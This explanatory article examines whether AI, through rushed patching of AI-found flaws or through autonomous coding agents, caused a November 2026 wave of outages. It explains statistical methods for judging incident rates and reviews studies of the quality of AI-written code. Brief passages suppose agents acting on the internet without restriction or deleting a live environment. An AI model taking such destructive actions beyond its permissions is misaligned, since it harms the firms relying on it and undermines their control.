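On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was relying on an unnamed tech industry contact, who theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm systems unable to keep up. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

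Marcus took the interview as an acknowledgement that AI might have played a part in many of the outages, and judged AI "partly responsible". The blog post proposes three ways AI could cause outages: inexperienced people shipping AI-written code, agents acting on the internet without restriction, and criminals or states exploiting AI. It gives no evidence linking any of the week's major outages to any of these. Marcus told Lichtenberg, "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents". He may be right, but doubt about the official explanations is not evidence for a particular alternative.

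Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the disruptions were connected, and added that patching security flaws can briefly disrupt a system. He was cautious about blaming AI but accepted that a rush to patch might be contributing, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Rush to Secure Systems May Be Causing Failures* (2026). Senator Mark Warner went further, saying in a statement that AI's speed at finding flaws was putting "tremendous strain on systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change" (quoted in Starks, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, 2026).

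At a House hearing on 18 November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also called the incidents unrelated, and Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences". Both could be right. Suppose ten drivers crash on ten different streets on an icy morning. No crash causes another, and each has its own explanation, such as worn tyres or a sharp bend, but the ice made all of them more likely. A rush to patch could similarly raise the rate of outages across the economy without linking any two of them. Finding no link between the outages therefore rules out a coordinated attack but not a common condition.

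### Did hurried patching cause the outages?

In the indirect route that Warner described, AI tools find flaws in software faster than people did, so software makers release more patches. Administrators then install more patches with less time to test them, and some break something. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that the risk of human error grows as the time to prepare a patch shrinks.

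There is good evidence for the start of this chain. Lichtenberg cites a recount that found 89,849 published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But the records don't show which flaws AI found, and IBM's security researchers wrote that their data "does not establish a direct causal relationship". The recount also found little growth in the flaws that most urgently need patching, so the number of rushed patches may have grown much less than the number of known flaws.

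The explanations for each outage offer only patchy support for the rest of the chain. Most come from the organisations themselves, as reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Kehoe adds details on Microsoft's servers, Whittaker on United's software and Lichtenberg on Chase's software release. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, gave the fullest account of the grounding of flights, reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

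| November | System | Explanation given | Was a security patch involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft 365 | A defect dating from July, which surfaced when traffic moved to servers short of capacity | Unknown |
| 13 | FAA network | Two incompatible types of router, with a switch from copper to fibre making the clash worse | Nothing suggests it |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | Unknown |
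| 16 | United Airlines | The failure of a tool for working out aircraft weights | Unknown |
| 17 | Apple | A faulty internal update | Unknown |
| 17 | NSA | Systems that did not restart after patching | Yes, according to Clayton |
| 17 | Marriott | A "technical issue" | Unknown |

Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to patching flaws that AI helped to find. Microsoft said that "AI / agents" had not caused its outage, but it did not explain what the defective network fix was for. Its statement could still be true if the fix was a rushed patch for a flaw that AI discovered. Several of the failures happened while someone was changing or maintaining a system, but this is common in outages and doesn't show whether the change was a security patch.

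The count also can't show whether AI raised the risk. If patches normally cause one in five large outages, and AI has doubled the number of patches without making each one riskier, large outages would rise by 20%, from 1.1 to 1.32 a week. The chance of a week with four or more would rise from 2.6% to 4.5%, so a week like November's would be unusual either way. The expected number in 30 days would rise from five to six. The actual number was about four, which fits slightly better with no rise, but neither this count nor the weekly one comes close to ruling out a rise.

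The longer-term trend gives some reason to doubt a large effect. Giles told Gioino that, leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022, while AI use grew enormously. Outages might have fallen faster without AI. A full account of the indirect route would also have to include the attacks that the patches prevented and the outages those attacks would have caused.

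### When the base rate is uncertain too

Downdetector's base rate comes from more than 50 large outages a year, so treating it as exact does little harm. A single company seldom has that much data. The invented firm had one severe outage in the 12 months before it adopted agents and four in the 6 months afterwards. If its true base rate were one a year, we would expect half an outage in six months, and the chance of four or more would be 0.18%. But a firm that averages two severe outages a year will often have just one, or none, in a given year, so the true rate could easily be higher than one. We need a method that allows for chance variation in both periods.

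The usual one is the exact conditional test for two Poisson rates. It takes the total of five outages as given and asks how they would be spread over the 18 months if the agents had made no difference. Each outage would then have a one-in-three chance of falling in the last 6 months, because these make up a third of the period. The chance that at least four of the five fall there is

P(4 or 5) = 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 10/243 + 1/243 = 11/243 ≈ 4.5%

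This is 25 times the figure we got by treating the base rate as exact. The test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the agents made no difference, not the probability that they are harmless.

The same method gives a range for the rate ratio. The observed ratio is 8, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 390. This interval contains every ratio under which a result at least this extreme, in the same direction, would have a probability of 2.5% or more. The data are therefore compatible with agents making outages slightly rarer or hundreds of times more common.

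The chance can be below 5% even though the interval includes 1, because the test was only for a rise, whereas the interval allows 2.5% for error in each direction. If the firm would have been just as interested in a fall, it should double the 4.5% to 9%. Choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided test after seeing the data is another way of fitting the test to the result.

Measuring exposure by the number of changes makes the evidence much weaker. The firm tripled its output, so three fifths of its changes came after the agents arrived. Each outage therefore had a three-in-five chance of falling in that period even if changes were no riskier than before.

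| | Exposure in months | Exposure in changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exposure with the agents | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Chance of four or more of the five outages | 4.5% | 34% |
| Rate ratio | 8 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval | 0.8 to 390 | 0.26 to 130 |

The firm therefore has some evidence that outages now happen more often, and almost none that each change has become riskier.

Even the 4.5% is fragile, because it depends on counting all five outages. If the outages in months 15 and 16 had a single origin, such as a repair that went wrong, there were only four independent events, three of them with the agents, and the chance rises to 1 in 9, or 11%. It also rises to 11% if someone decides that one of the four later outages was not severe, or if the firm did the calculation *because* of the outage in month 18. In that last case, the outage was bound to fall at the end of the period, so it carries no information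 about the rate and only the other four count.

Even if chance alone would be unlikely to produce the incident count, confounding could still explain it, because the test accounts only for chance. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gives the example of a junction that gets wider lanes at the same time as a new stoplight. Either could explain a change in accident numbers.

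### How many incidents a comparison needs

A test's *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If agents doubled the monthly rate of outages at the invented firm, each of its five outages would have an even chance of falling in the last 6 months. Four or more would fall in that period only 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the firm would find no convincing evidence that its risk had doubled.

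When power is low, the results that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. With five outages, only a split of four to one or five to none reaches the 5% level, so the observed ratio must be at least 8. If the true ratio is 2, every significant result will overstate it at least fourfold. Alarming ratios from a handful of incidents are therefore likely to shrink as more data come in, even if the deployment did raise risk.

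The table shows how many incidents a firm would need for 80% power, assuming equal exposure before and after deployment and a two-sided test. The last column is based on a rate of one severe outage a year without the agents.

| True rate ratio | Incidents needed in total | Years needed before and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 190 | 76 |
| 2 | about 70 | 23 |
| 3 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 5 | about 17 | 3 |
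| 10 | about 9 | 0.8 |

A single firm can thus detect a tenfold rise in severe outages within a year or so, but it will never detect a doubling from severe outages alone. To do that, it would have to count something more frequent, such as failed changes or emergency repairs, and assume that these rise and fall with severe outages, or pool its records with other firms.

A larger count, such as Downdetector's, makes a change easier to detect. At 1.1 large outages a week, about 21 weeks of data before some date and 21 weeks after it would be enough to detect a doubling. If we treat the base rate as known, ten weeks are enough. We would expect 11 large outages in that time at the old rate and 22 at twice that rate. Raising the alarm at 18 or more would catch a doubling 83% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time. With the overdispersion assumed earlier, false alarms would rise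 to about 9%. But a 20% increase, like the one in the patching example, would take about three years to detect with the same power, even without overdispersion.

Small numbers make reassuring records just as hard to interpret. Suppose another firm has two severe outages in the year before it adopts agents and two in the year after. The observed ratio is 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 14. A short record with no outages is also weak evidence of a low outage rate. An agent that causes outages at a true rate of 3 per 1,000 changes would still make 1,000 changes without an outage 5% of the time.

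## Finding when the rate changed

The exact test compared outages before and after the end of month 12 because the firm knew its agents had arrived then. But people often start by noticing that outages have become more common, then look for the date when this began and ask what else happened around that time. A *changepoint* is a date when the underlying incident rate changes. Statisticians have methods for locating one and for judging whether the rate changed at all.

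### Britain's coal-mining disasters

The standard test case for these methods is a list of 191 accidents in British coal mines between 1851 and 1962 that each killed at least ten people. There were 127 in the 41 years to the end of 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the next 71 years, or 0.9 a year.

Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman published a Bayesian analysis of the list in 1986. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, the probability given to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and uses the data to turn it into a *posterior*. Here each hypothesis is a possible date for the change, with one Poisson rate before it and another after. Dates that make the actual record more probable gain probability relative to the others. According to *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018), Raftery and Akman concluded that most of the decline happened abruptly,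 sometime around 1887 to 1895.

Later analyses gave broadly the same results. *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process* (2018) used a similar model and estimated that the rate changed in 1890, with a 95% interval from 1886 to 1896. The estimated rate fell from 3.05 disasters a year to 0.92.

The rate clearly changed. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) calculated that the record is about six trillion times as probable with one change as with none. The year of the change is much less certain. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) found that 1891 was the most likely year, but with a probability of only 23%.

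A difference of a few years in the date of the change matters a great deal to anyone looking for its cause. The obvious candidate is the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887, a safety law that took effect on 1 January 1888 (Lancaster University, *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters*, 2022). Using the best-fitting rates before and after each date, the disaster record is only about 2.4 times as probable if the rate changed at the end of 1891 as if it changed on the day the law took effect.

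### Fitting a break to five outages

The invented firm had outages in months 7, 13, 15, 16 and 18. Suppose we don't know when it adopted agents and want to find the changepoint from the outages alone. The simplest method has four steps.

1. Fit a single rate to the whole record: five outages in 18 months, or 0.28 a month.
2. For every possible break, fit one rate to the months before it and another to the months after it. For a break after month 12, these are 1/12 and 4/6.
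3. Measure how much better the two rates fit than the single rate.
4. Allow for having tried every break and picked the best.

The usual measure for the third step is the likelihood-ratio statistic. If there are a outages in the m months before the break and b in the n months after it, the statistic is

2 × [a ln(a/m) + b ln(b/n) − (a + b) ln((a + b)/(m + n))]

where ln is the natural logarithm and a term with no outages counts as zero. The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The table shows it for some of the 17 possible breaks.

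| Break after month | Outages before | Outages after | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 4.05 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 3.54 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 4.60 |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 2.26 |
| 14 | 2 | 3 | 3.30 |

The best-fitting break is after month 12, when the agents arrived, but a break after month 6 fits almost as well. The record is only 1.3 times as probable with the later break, and if the rate rose at the earlier one, the agents cannot have caused the rise. The statistic also falls from 4.05 to 0.82 when the break moves past the outage in month 7, so the estimated date depends heavily on that one event.

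When exposure is measured in changes, the best-fitting break is the earlier one, after month 6, with a statistic of 2.2. The statistic for month 12 drops to 0.9 because the tripled output accounts for much of the rise in outages. Anyone who used the best-fitting date to decide whether to blame the agents would reach opposite conclusions under the two measures of exposure.

### Allowing for the search

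For a break at a date chosen in advance, analysts usually compare the statistic with 3.84, which it should exceed about 5% of the time if the rate never changed. This cut-off comes from an *asymptotic* approximation, which becomes more accurate as the number of events grows but is rough with only five. The approximation gives a chance of about 1.6% of seeing a rise as marked as the one after month 12, whereas the exact test gave 4.5%.

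The 3.84 cut-off is much too lenient for a date found by searching. Suppose five outages fall at random over 18 months with no change in the rate. The statistic will exceed 3.84 for at least one of the 17 possible breaks about 36% of the time. That figure would be 58% if the breaks were independent tests, but neighbouring breaks divide the outages in nearly the same way. A cut-off of about 7.5 would bring false alarms back down to 5%.

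The firm's best statistic, 4.6, is well below this. A constant rate would produce a best statistic of at least 4.6 28% of the time, or 14% if we count only rises. The yearly coal-mining counts give a best statistic of about 70, which would still be significant after any reasonable correction for the search.

A Bayesian analysis makes the allowance automatically by averaging over all the candidate dates. Suppose we give the rate on each side of the break the same exponential prior, with a mean of two outages a year. If we fix the break after month 12, the firm's record is 2.8 times as probable with a change as without one. If we instead treat a break after any month as equally likely, the figure falls to 1.5, because most of the other dates fit the record badly. Given that there was a change, a break after month 12 and a break after month 6 each have a probability of 11%.

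### Watching for a change as it happens

A firm that has just deployed agents would rather not wait 18 months for this analysis. Several methods update the evidence as incidents arrive. Each has a setting that lets the firm detect a change sooner if it accepts more false alarms.

#### CUSUM charts

*Change-Point Problems*, an annotated reading list, traces the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Each month, the analyst adds the number of outages to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

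The allowance should lie between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. An allowance of 0.2 a month is about right for distinguishing one outage a year from four. The invented firm's total then rises to 0.8 in month 7 and falls back to zero by month 11. It reaches 1.4 in month 15 and 2.2 in month 16, so a threshold of 1 would raise the alarm in month 15 and a threshold of 2 would raise it in month 16.

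The higher threshold delays the alarm by only a month here, but by more on average. If outages jump to four a year, the chart takes an average of about 7 months to signal the change with a threshold of 1 and 13 months with a threshold of 2. But the higher threshold also raises the average time between false alarms from about four years to 19. These figures assume that the normal rate is one outage a year. If it is two, a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about every four years, so one quiet year is a poor basis for setting up the chart.

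#### Charts of the time between events

When most months have no incidents, it can be simpler to plot the gaps between incidents. The analyst chooses how short a gap must be to trigger an alarm. At a constant rate of one outage a year, 5% of gaps are shorter than about 19 days. A 19-day limit therefore gives one false alarm per 20 outages on average, or one every 20 years. If the rate rises to four a year, the chart takes 16 months on average to raise an alarm, somewhat longer than the CUSUM chart with a similar rate of false alarms.

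Charting the combined length of several gaps between outages makes better use of the data than charting each gap separately. The firm's last three gaps, from month 13 to month 18, add up to about five months. If outages happened once a year on average, three gaps would be that short less than 1% of the time. But grouping gaps delays the first possible alarm until more outages have happened.

A chart of gaps can also show an improvement, though slowly. A firm that had averaged one outage a year would need three years without an outage before the gap was longer than 95% of those expected at the old rate.

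#### Bayesian online changepoint detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the probability of every possible "run length", the time since the rate last changed. When a new count arrives, runs that predicted it well gain probability. The method also allows a small chance, the *hazard*, that the rate has just changed and a new run has begun.

The hazard is 1/λ, where λ is the typical time between changes. The analyst must choose this λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the Poisson formula. Adams and MacKay used 1,000 weeks, about 19 years, for the coal-mining data. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive, which also makes it react more readily to runs of bad luck. The method outputs probabilities, so the analyst must also decide which probability is high enough to act on.

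A firm could detect that the rate had changed long before it could say when, because early estimates of the date can be unreliable. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) ran an online method on the coal-mining data and found that the most probable run length jumped from year to year. The estimate settled on a change in 1891, the 41st year, only once the method had another 25 to 30 years of data.

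#### PELT

PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) looks for any number of breaks in a whole record, and an analyst can rerun it as the record grows. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley designed it for long series with many changes in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It divides the record into segments, adds up how badly a constant rate fits each one, adds a penalty for every break, and chooses the division with the lowest total. To save time, it permanently discards any date that can no longer be the most recent break in the best division. Abraham and colleagues have applied PELT to AI incident reports.

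The analyst chooses the penalty. With the usual measure of fit, a single break after month 12 improves the firm's total by 4.6, the same figure as the likelihood-ratio statistic, so PELT selects that break over none if the penalty is below 4.6. Killick and colleagues mention two common choices. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each extra parameter a break introduces, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of data points, which is 2.9 for 18 months. A break introduces one parameter, the new rate, or two if its date is also counted.

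| Penalty per break | Where it comes from | Breaks found in the firm's record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIC, counting the rate only | Three, after months 6, 7 and 12 |
| 2.9 | BIC, counting the rate only | One, after month 12 |
| 4 | AIC, counting the rate and the date | One, after month 12 |
| 5.8 | BIC, counting the rate and the date | None |

The lowest penalty treats month 7 as a separate period of high risk, which a single outage does not justify. The highest penalty avoids such mistakes but delays detection. If outages continued at the firm's recent rate, PELT with the highest penalty would not detect the break until about month 26.

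### Other explanations for a break

Even if we knew for certain that the rate changed, and exactly when, we would not know why. The coal industry changed in several ways around 1890. In addition to the 1887 Act, the Miners' Federation, a trade union, was formed in late 1889, and labour productivity fell sharply at the end of the 1880s. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015), citing Raftery and Akman, explains that the union may have made miners safer and that lower productivity may have left less opportunity for disasters, which is a change in exposure. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference* points out that the analyses also did not correct for the size of the industry.

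A different model can give different dates, and therefore different possible causes. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) allowed two changes and placed them at 1886 and 1947. The first now comes before the Act, and the second is two years after the end of the Second World War. Something important happens in most industries every few years, so an analyst who looks for an explanation after finding the date will usually find one.

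An outage count also cannot separate the effect of the agents from the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as staff cuts or a new cloud supplier.

Adoption may not have a single date. If the agents' share of the work rises gradually from month 8 to month 18, the risk may rise gradually too, but a method that assumes a sudden break will still report one. In the coal-mining data, *Locally adaptive smoothing* found either a steep drop or a gradual decline, depending on the prior it used for how the rate could change. It favored the steep drop partly because of what historians know about the industry. For an AI deployment, records of how much work the agents did each month would be a better guide than the shape of the outage curve.

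A change in the rules for recording incidents can produce a sharp break in the recorded rate with no change in risk. The magazine Mother Jones keeps a list of mass shootings in the United States. For attacks from 2013 onward, it lowered its threshold from four people killed to three, following a change in federal law. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference* applied the old threshold to the whole list and still found a rising rate. A firm nervous about its new AI agents could easily make a similar change by classifying 30-minute outages as severe when it used to require an hour.

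#### Regression to the mean

The timing of adoption may depend on recent luck. Suppose many firms average two severe outages a year, and some of them adopt a new tool after a year with four or more. Those adopters will have averaged about 4.5 outages that year. If the tool does nothing, they will still average two the next year, and the tool will appear to have cut outages by more than half. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results to return to normal after a period selected for being unusually bad.

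The timing of approval can also make agents look dangerous. Suppose managers approve agents only after a year with no more than one severe outage, because their systems seem stable. If the true rate is still two outages a year, these firms will have averaged 0.67 in the year before approval. Their average will triple after the agents arrive, even if the agents have no effect.

The invented firm had one severe outage in the year before it adopted agents. If that quiet year was the reason for adopting them, the firm should estimate its base rate from earlier years. A higher base rate would not necessarily explain the whole rise. At a true rate of two a year, the chance of four or more outages in six months is only 1.9%, though that is ten times the chance at one a year.

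### Fixing the date beforehand

Much of the trouble comes from choosing the date after seeing the outages. Akman and Raftery's (1986) *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, a companion to their Bayesian analysis, distinguishes a test for a change at any date from a test for a change at a particular date. Even with a constant outage rate, the chance of a rise as marked as the one the firm saw is 4.5% if it named the end of month 12 before looking at its outages, but 14% if it searched for the best date. The search raises the chance because a random rise at any of the dates would count.

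The firm also needs to choose which outcome to test before it looks at the data. If it also tracked failed changes, customer complaints, security alerts and emergency repairs, it would have five chances to find an alarming rise. If the five outcomes were independent and each had a 4.5% chance of showing such a rise by luck, at least one would do so 21% of the time.

The firm should also decide how long after deployment it expects the effect to appear. Some failures are immediate, such as an agent deleting a live environment, while others take months to appear, like the July defect behind Microsoft's November outage. Looking only for an immediate effect could miss these delayed failures, but accepting any delay would let an analyst attribute almost any later cluster of incidents to the agents. Allowing the break to come at any point up to three months after deployment would raise the chance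 of a false result from 4.5% to 6.6%, a modest increase that is worth accepting if the firm has a reason to expect a delay.

A usable plan can be short. Before month 13, the firm could write that it will count outages lasting over an hour, compare the first six months after deployment with the previous three years, and keep the definition of an outage fixed until the comparison is done. It should also record how many changes it ships each month, so that it can calculate outages per change as well as per month. If it can choose when to deploy, it should avoid the month it replaces its cloud supplier. If the two coincide, even a correct prediction would fit both explanations equally well, and the firm would need a comparison with systems that had only the deployment or only the new supplier.

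## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

A firm that adopts agents in the same month as a new cloud supplier needs to know how many outages it would have had with the new supplier alone. It can't observe that number, but it can estimate it using other teams, firms or software changes as a comparison. The designs below are ordered roughly from the most trustworthy comparison to the least.

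### Random assignment

A firm could randomly assign each task to an agent or an engineer. Difficult tasks, fragile systems and careless reviewers would then be about equally common in both groups, including any the firm had never thought to record. With enough tasks, a clear difference in failures would have to come from whether an agent or an engineer did the work.

If the firm randomly assigns agents to single tasks, it measures the effect per change. Randomly assigning them to whole teams comes closer to measuring the total effect, because teams with agents can also ship more changes. But if all the teams share overloaded reviewers, the comparison teams' results will get worse too, and the experiment will understate the harm.

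A firm with only one team could randomise months instead. Suppose the invented firm had picked six of its 18 months at random and used agents only in those. It again had outages in five different months, four of them among the six it picked. If agents made no difference, a random draw would include at least four of the five outage months only 2.2% of the time. This calculation doesn't need the Poisson assumptions, and it already allows for the chance that the draw coincided with something else, such as the new supplier. Randomising by month works poorly, though, if an agent's mistake can cause an outage after the firm has switched the agents off.

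Outages are rare, so even a randomised experiment would need many changes to detect an effect on them. If one change in 2,000 causes an outage without agents, the experiment would need about 93,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Speed is much easier to study. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite small randomised experiments in which AI coding tools raised productivity, measured by task time, by 21% to 56%. They also cite experiments on the security of the code, which had mixed results, but they knew of no earlier study that had systematically measured the effect on the quality of whole projects.

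### Staggered rollout

Many firms introduce a tool to one team at a time. If they choose the order at random, they get a randomised experiment in which every team eventually receives the tool. Suppose three teams start using agents in months 7, 13 and 19, and the firm changes cloud supplier in month 13. From month 13 to month 18, the third team has the new supplier but no agents, so the firm can use that team's outages to estimate the effect of the new supplier alone.

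More often, managers choose the order, and the most eager teams or those with the most stable systems get the tool first. A comparison can still work, but it depends on an assumption about how the teams would have fared without the tool.

Two-way fixed effects, a common type of regression, can understate the harm because it compares teams that have just adopted agents partly with teams that already have them. If the early adopters' risk is still rising, the increase among later adopters looks smaller than it is. He et al. avoid this by fitting a model only to observations from before adoption and from projects that never adopted. They use the model to predict what each adopter's outcome would have been without the tool, then subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.

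### Difference-in-differences

When adoption was not randomly assigned, the usual method is *difference-in-differences*. It takes the change in a group that adopted the tool and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Suppose we find ten firms that are similar to the invented one but never adopted agents. Together they had ten severe outages in months 1 to 12 and another ten in months 13 to 18, so their rate also doubled. The table shows all the counts as outages per firm per year.

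| | Months 1 to 12 | Months 13 to 18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopted agents | 1 | 8 | +7 |
| Ten firms without agents | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | +6 |

The estimated effect is six extra outages a year, or three of the four that the firm had in its six months with agents. The firm's outage rate rose eightfold while the other firms' rate doubled, so the estimated ratio falls from 8 to 4. The evidence against chance is also weaker. If agents made no difference, an exact test gives a 24% probability that the firm's outages would be at least this concentrated in the later period, up from 4.5% before accounting for the other firms. The ratio per software change is only about 1.3 if the other firms' output stayed level.

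The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without agents, the adopter's outages would have changed as the other firms' did. Analysts can't test this directly, so they check whether outages at the adopter and the other firms rose and fell together before adoption. A firm with only one outage in the previous year provides very little data for that check.

The assumption that, without the AI, the adopter's outages would have changed as the other firms' did can mean a change by the same number or by the same proportion. Suppose the comparison firms go from two outages a year to four, and the adopter goes from one to three. Both rise by two, so subtraction shows no effect. But the comparison firms' outages doubled while the adopter's tripled, so division gives a ratio of 1.5. The analyst should choose between subtraction and division before seeing the results.

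### Synthetic control

A firm that adopts an AI rarely has a close match among other firms. *Synthetic control* builds one from a weighted average of several firms, such as 60% of one and 40% of another. The weights are chosen so that the average follows the adopter's record as closely as possible before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the adopter's record and this average after adoption.

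To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the analyst pretends that each comparison firm adopted agents on the same date as the real adopter and calculates its gap in the same way. If the real adopter's gap is the largest among 20 firms, the chance of that happening by luck is about 5%, provided the adopter was no different from the others to begin with.

The method needs a long and detailed history. Almost any mixture of firms can reproduce a year with one outage, so a good match on severe outages would mean very little. The method works better for events that happen every week, like failed deployments.

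### Matched comparisons

Comparing people or changes that use AI with those that don't can mislead if it ignores history, because the two groups may have differed anyway. Uber found that engineers who use AI agents on at least 20 days a month produce 52% more *pull requests* (proposed sets of code changes) than colleagues who use AI less. This doesn't establish that agents raised output, since the heavy users may have been more productive before they had agents. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, also complains that the figure doesn't measure quality.

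Matching reduces this problem by pairing each AI-assisted change with a human one of the same kind from the same project and month. When there are too many characteristics to match one by one, analysts often combine them into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability of using the AI given those characteristics. Matching cannot account for characteristics that nobody recorded. If engineers keep the changes that worry them and give the AI the rest, the code may not show which changes worried them.

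Matching on a mediator is also a mistake. For example, the size of a change is a mediator if agents tend to write larger changes and larger changes fail more often.

### Designs that use only the failures

Some firms keep good records only of their outages. Epidemiologists have two study designs for this situation, both of which use each case as its own comparison.

The *case-crossover* design compares the period just before each outage with another period when nothing failed, such as the same hour a week earlier. Suppose a firm has 20 outages. For nine of them, an agent's change went live in the hour before the outage but not in the comparison hour. For three, a change went live only in the comparison hour. The other eight don't affect the estimate, because their two hours were alike. The estimated ratio is 9/3, or 3, and a split of at least nine to three would happen by chance about 7%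 of the time. Permanent differences between systems cannot explain the result, because the firm has compared each system only with itself.

Any change to a live system can break it, so the firm should repeat the calculation for engineers' changes. If that also gives 3, the agents are no riskier than the engineers. Growing use of agents can also make them look riskier than they are, because there will be fewer agent changes a week before the outage even if agent changes are harmless. Taking some comparison hours from after the outage helps, unless the outage itself made the firm stop using agents.

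This design suits sudden failures that follow soon after a particular change, such as an agent deleting a live environment, but it does not work for agents that run all the time or for code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

A *self-controlled case series* allows longer periods. It compares each firm's outage rate with and without agents, using only firms that had at least one outage. The exact test on the invented firm is this calculation for a single firm. If many firms adopted agents at different times, the analyst can also adjust for industry-wide trends.

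The series is misleading if an outage affects whether the firm keeps using agents. If a firm drops agents after the first outage that happens while it is using them, its period with agents will be short and end in an outage. Its outage rate for that period will look high even if the agents did not contribute to the outage.

### Does AI-assisted code fail more often?

The more careful studies of adoption measure code quality rather than outages. He et al. compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 matched controls. Most of the adoptions came between August 2024 and March 2025. The outcomes included code complexity and warnings from a static analyser, which is software that looks for likely problems in code without running it. Cursor increased the warnings by 30% (95% interval about 18% to 44%) and complexity by 42% (about 27% to 57%).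 The adopters and controls had shown no clear difference in trend before adoption.

Many of the extra warnings seem to have come from extra code. In a second model, which also accounted for how each project's past affected its later state, codebase size explained most of the variation in warnings, and Cursor had no clear separate effect. Code complexity was still about 9% higher with Cursor. Some of the control projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with work done without AI. Static analysers also raise false alarms, and a 30% rise in warnings does not necessarily mean that failures rose by 30%, or at all.

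Researchers have since extended the design to more autonomous tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, and separates projects that already used AI editors from those that did not. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) follows Java projects from six months before adoption to six months after, counting structural flaws per thousand lines of code. This rate would miss any harm that comes only from having more code.

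*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written instructions for AI tools to a smaller loss of quality in software projects. Of the 509 projects it traced that adopted AI tools, 273 had such instructions. Those projects were also much more popular and active than the rest, so the instructions may partly be a sign that a project was already well run.

#### Builds and reverts

Reverts are closer to outages than build failures are, since a revert undoes a change that has already been merged, often because it broke something. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. AI-generated C++ failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but was reverted about 0.9 times as often.

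This is probably because Google's checks caught the mistakes. Reviewers raised 1.9 times as many objections that had to be resolved before an AI-generated change could go in. The low revert rate therefore depends on both the AI and the reviewers, and a company with weaker review shouldn't expect the same rate. These ratios also don't account for differences between the changes. The typical AI-generated change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human one, and engineers may have used AI for different work.

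In public projects, the result of this comparison depends on the agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for changes that were reverted within 90 days of being merged.

| Who wrote the change | Share reverted | Odds of a revert relative to human changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
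| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

The pooled revert rate for the five agents mostly reflects Codex, which made about three quarters of the agent changes. That rate is about 7.7%, which would make "AI" look a third safer than people, but none of the other four agents had a rate clearly below the human one, and Devin's was clearly above it.

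The human and agent changes are less closely matched than they first appear. The human changes came from 810 projects, which supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert comparison covers more than 23,000 agent changes, so most of them must have come from other projects. Kraishan also detected reverts by checking one file per change and reading the messages attached to later edits of that file. This method misses problems that someone fixed without calling the fix a revert, and it may count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file.

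#### Failures in live systems

Evidence about live systems comes mostly from surveys and from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google Cloud, draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Its measure of instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident. People who used AI more reported more instability. DORA found the same in 2024, estimating 7.2% more instability for every 25% increase in AI adoption.

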